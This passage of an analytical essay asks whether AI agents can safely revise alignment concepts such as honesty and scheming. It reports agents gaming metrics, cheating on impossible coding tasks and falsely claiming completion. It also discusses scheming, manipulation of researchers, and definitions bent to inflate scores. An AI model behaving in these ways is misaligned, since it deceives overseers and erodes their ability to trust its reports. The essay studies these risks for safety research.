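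Carlsmith agreed that having this thought takes conceptual skill, but he would not call it conceptual research, because biologists can test the explanation once an AI system proposes it. The reader replied that this covers only the ideas a system does propose. If someone asks whether a paper lacks a key concept, a person can usually check any concept the system names, but has nothing to check if the system replies that nothing is missing. He added that language models had sometimes failed to point out a serious confusion in ideas he showed them.

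Carlsmith answered that other fields have the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient network design cannot tell whether the AI has overlooked a better one, and it has strong commercial reasons to find better ways of asking. This answer is fair for AI systems that are not deliberately withholding ideas. But missing a concept in a safety assessment is more serious than missing a more efficient design, because researchers might then release a dangerous system. Another commenter suggested a more modest standard, that AI systems should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. This seems more achievable, because human researchers miss concepts too.

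Developers could partly measure the ability to notice a gap. Suppose they remove a key concept from 100 papers and leave another 100 intact, and a system reports a gap in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. If half of all new papers have such a gap, then after a report that nothing is missing, the chance of a gap is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

A clean report is then some evidence that there is no gap. But developers can only remove concepts they know about. If the system caught just 20% of the gaps that nobody had thought of, the chance of a gap after a clean report would be about 47%, barely below the initial 50%.

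*Training AI to do alignment research* suggests a test closer to the second situation. Developers would withhold all training data from after 2020, then see whether agents discover the key results that major fields produced later. This test has the weaknesses of any test with a cut-off date, including leaked facts, but the missing ideas would at least be ones that people had not yet had in 2020.

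Models may also find this skill hard to learn. A reply in the discussion of *Value generalisation 2* cites research on human expertise to argue that people do not recognise an unfamiliar situation, or a feature missing from their first assessment, by reasoning in words. If so, text may contain little trace of how they do it. But this argument is about people, and models may find another way.

### Which honesty people want

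Carlsmith returned to the least checkable part of the problem in a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He describes philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers propose an analysis, for example that knowledge is justified true belief, and test it on odd cases. Someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief, but most people would say she does not know the time. Philosophers then adjust the analysis, or sometimes their verdict on the case, until the two fit together.

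For ethical concepts, Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People would still care how an AI system did it, so he wants systems that extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to become capable of this and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

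His main example is manipulation, and he thinks honesty may raise similar problems. A very capable sales model could predict how each wording would affect a buyer. It could not always ask people which wordings are acceptable, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or the answer might depend on how the model described the choice. In that last case, asking for guidance could itself be manipulative.

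Alignment probably needs some of its concepts revised, but not all. Carlsmith points out that nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill people or copy itself out of its developers' control. People also often get concepts wrong without disaster. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might still act honestly in every case that matters. He therefore suggests first building systems that avoid the obvious dangers, then using them to work on the subtler questions. Researchers may need to refine the concept of manipulation before building those first systems, because the systems could manipulate the researchers who work with them.

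Reflection can also lead a system away from a good concept. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts committed to honesty, decides on further thought that other values outweigh it, and begins to deceive people. Developers could reduce this risk by separating the concepts that agents study from the rules that models follow. An agent could propose a new definition of honesty for the tests, while the sales model kept its old rule against false statements until people approved a better one.

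### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The programme ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reviewers would catch the important mistakes, even if no agent was trying to deceive them.

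Even that probability depends on the concept of scheming, which is unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues say that an agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They note that Carlsmith's 2023 definition is narrower, covering only agents that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An agent that hid some other kind of objective would be a schemer under their definition but not under his, so the same evidence could support two different probabilities.

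Producing the assessment involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no precise criteria either, but people are good at it. Deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a more capable model is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors in such tasks may be harder to spot than people's:

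1. **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people overlook.
2. **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.
3. **Correlation.** Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are likely to coincide.
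4. **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research, which makes it harder to see how the results depend on each other.
5. **Arguments people cannot follow.** A solution might rest on concepts or rules of thumb that are foreign to human thought.

Correlation between papers can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers share an assumption, and after reading them there is still a 20% chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. A faulty definition is one such shared assumption. Ten studies of the sales model that all counted false statements would give consistent results and miss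 the same problem.

None of the first four reasons requires an agent to revise a concept. An agent that never goes beyond step 2 can still make alien mistakes, make the same errors as its copies and produce more papers than anyone can read. The fifth reason depends partly on new concepts, although readers can also fail to follow an argument made of thousands of familiar steps. Most of the warning therefore applies to today's agents.

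Bowkis and colleagues also describe a later stage, at which agents supply new research paradigms and metrics. Their examples are weak-to-strong generalisation and PGR, both of which people invented. People would then evaluate the results much as a funding body does, while safety assessments drifted towards concepts and structures that people do not recognise. A flaw in an agent-designed metric would spread to all later research that used it. This part of the argument requires agents that can work at step 3 or above, and there is very little evidence of such work so far. If agents never reach that step, people will keep control of the metrics, but any fault in them will last until a person notices it.

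Overall, the case rests more on reasoning than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues do not compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29% of samples. But they say many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

### Leaving a faulty concept alone, or bending it

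An agent that never questions a faulty concept can produce a report as encouraging as one from an agent that rewrites the concept to suit its results. In the car example, the first agent keeps reporting 98%. The second accepts that misleading people matters, but adds that anyone who could have asked a follow-up question was not misled. This removes most of the 280 buyers from the count, so the score rises even though the model's answers have not changed.

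Agents have shown tendencies in both directions, though not yet when revising concepts. Some kept a textbook answer even after researchers had reversed the data to contradict it, and Anthropic's agents found several ways to raise their score on performance gap recovered (PGR) without solving the problem it was meant to measure.

Precautions against one risk tend to increase the other. If developers freeze every definition, they prevent agents from correcting definitions as well as distorting them. If developers reward agents for finding faults in definitions, agents may favor faults that lower their scores. But a higher score doesn't prove cheating. Someone who stops counting agreed role-play as lying will raise a model's honesty score and will probably be right to do so.

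Several checks could help to tell a good redefinition from a convenient one:

- Score old and new models under both definitions. This separates the effect of the new wording from the effect of any training.
- Ask people to apply the proposed definition to a sample of cases without knowing which model produced them or how the overall score would change.
- Require a prediction that the old definition does not make, and test it on new data.
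- Keep the agent that proposes a definition separate from the agents whose methods it will score.

An agent's redefinition of a concept deserves more trust if it lowers the agent's own score than if it raises it. A lower score is not conclusive, however, because the agent might accept it now to make its later progress look larger.

### Whether alignment can improve its concepts as thermometry did

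Each improvement in the concept of temperature needed an inherited standard, a conflict that exposed its faults, and a way to judge that the replacement was better. Alignment has plenty of inherited standards, such as people's everyday judgements about lying and researchers' benchmarks. These don't need to be accurate, just as bodily sensation didn't need to be an accurate measure of temperature. But they give less guidance as AI behaviour becomes less like anything people do. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that must decide whether a complex exchange involving a million bots counts as manipulation, and nobody has an everyday judgement about that.

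Mild failures can reveal conflicts, as when buyers come back and complain about their engines. But some failures would be too damaging to observe even once. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers have to make sure that an AI system rejects catastrophic options but cannot safely test for this directly. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment with physics, where further work eventually corrected the belief in the ether. That mistake lasted for decades but endangered nobody. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

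Researchers can look for conflicts in safer settings, such as weaker models, simulations and models deliberately trained to misbehave. This is a reasonable substitute for testing stronger systems if the same concept applies to them. It may not, a problem called model splintering, and these experiments are least informative in that case, when revising the concept would matter most.

Judging the replacement is harder still. Regnault relied on agreement between thermometers, and alignment researchers could likewise check whether several measures of honesty agree. But agents with the same training might agree because they share a mistake. Agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as a model's statements, its listeners' beliefs and its internal representations, would be more convincing. Even that would not be enough for the ethical part of the question, because, as Carlsmith points out,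 moral philosophers never get the kind of feedback from which forecasters eventually learn whether they were right.

Alignment research can therefore meet the first need fairly well, the second only for failures people can survive, and the third only in part. That is enough to improve measures of everyday dishonesty step by step, but not enough to rely on the same process to correct a mistaken concept of scheming in a system powerful enough to take control.

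### Who should change the definitions

In the simplest arrangement, which both of Anthropic's studies used, people set the concepts and agents test methods. Agents cannot change the definition of success, and when a definition proves faulty, it is clear who was responsible. This arrangement also fits what agents can currently do. But people are not especially good at setting concepts, as their long attachment to the ether suggests, and they are slow to revise them. In the August study, agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human ideas. If people needed six months to revise a definition, agents could repeat that process almost 700 times under the old definition, finding more of its loopholes as they went.

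The delay could also lead companies to hand safety research itself to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to do this once AI starts improving itself. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, fears that humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust". This argument is weaker if AI develops more slowly, because human delay would then do much less harm.

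In a second arrangement, agents propose concepts and people decide which to adopt. This helps because a missing concept is usually easier to recognise than to think of. It also reduces the delay, because agents can keep working with the old definition while people consider the new one. The people deciding would need to resist proposals that are merely persuasive, and they would learn nothing about concepts that no agent proposed. They might also receive far too many proposals to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring it on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those papers. This would save reading time, but if every original study shared a faulty definition of honesty, the condensed version could reproduce the fault and still score well.

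Agents could also do both jobs under scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones, and another has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Having agents do both jobs would be the fastest arrangement and could draw on concepts that people would never have found. The hope is that if the first AI systems in charge are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they will make their successors more so, and small initial faults will shrink over time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this a "Basin of Good Deference".

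Redwood Research wants AI systems to stay corrigible, meaning they continue to accept correction from people, and expects them to refine and clarify the edge cases of corrigibility as needed. This would involve concept revision, because the systems would be redefining the property that lets people correct them. If they made the definition slightly too narrow, people might lose the ability to reverse the change.

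Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at more than 90%, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over other dangers. That estimate depends heavily on the good start. Redwood sets scheming aside as a separate problem, says it is unclear how easily developers could reach the basin, and warns that rushing to hand over control would carry huge risks.

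Bowkis and colleagues explain why scalable oversight may not provide that start. Breaking a question about scheming into smaller ones still leaves judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share hidden assumptions. Training agents on easier tasks has a similar weakness. Developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. In the car example, this agent could learn to predict the 98% perfectly and still fail to detect that the model misleads its customers.

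Developers can use different arrangements for different tasks. Redwood Research expects them to trust AI systems with some tasks well before others, and the car example suggests where to begin. Agents could already test hypotheses about why the model misleads people. They could also propose new measures, as long as people checked those measures against clear cases before adopting them. People would keep the decision about what honesty should mean for longest, because a wrong answer there could go uncorrected and nobody has yet shown that agents can revise such a concept well.
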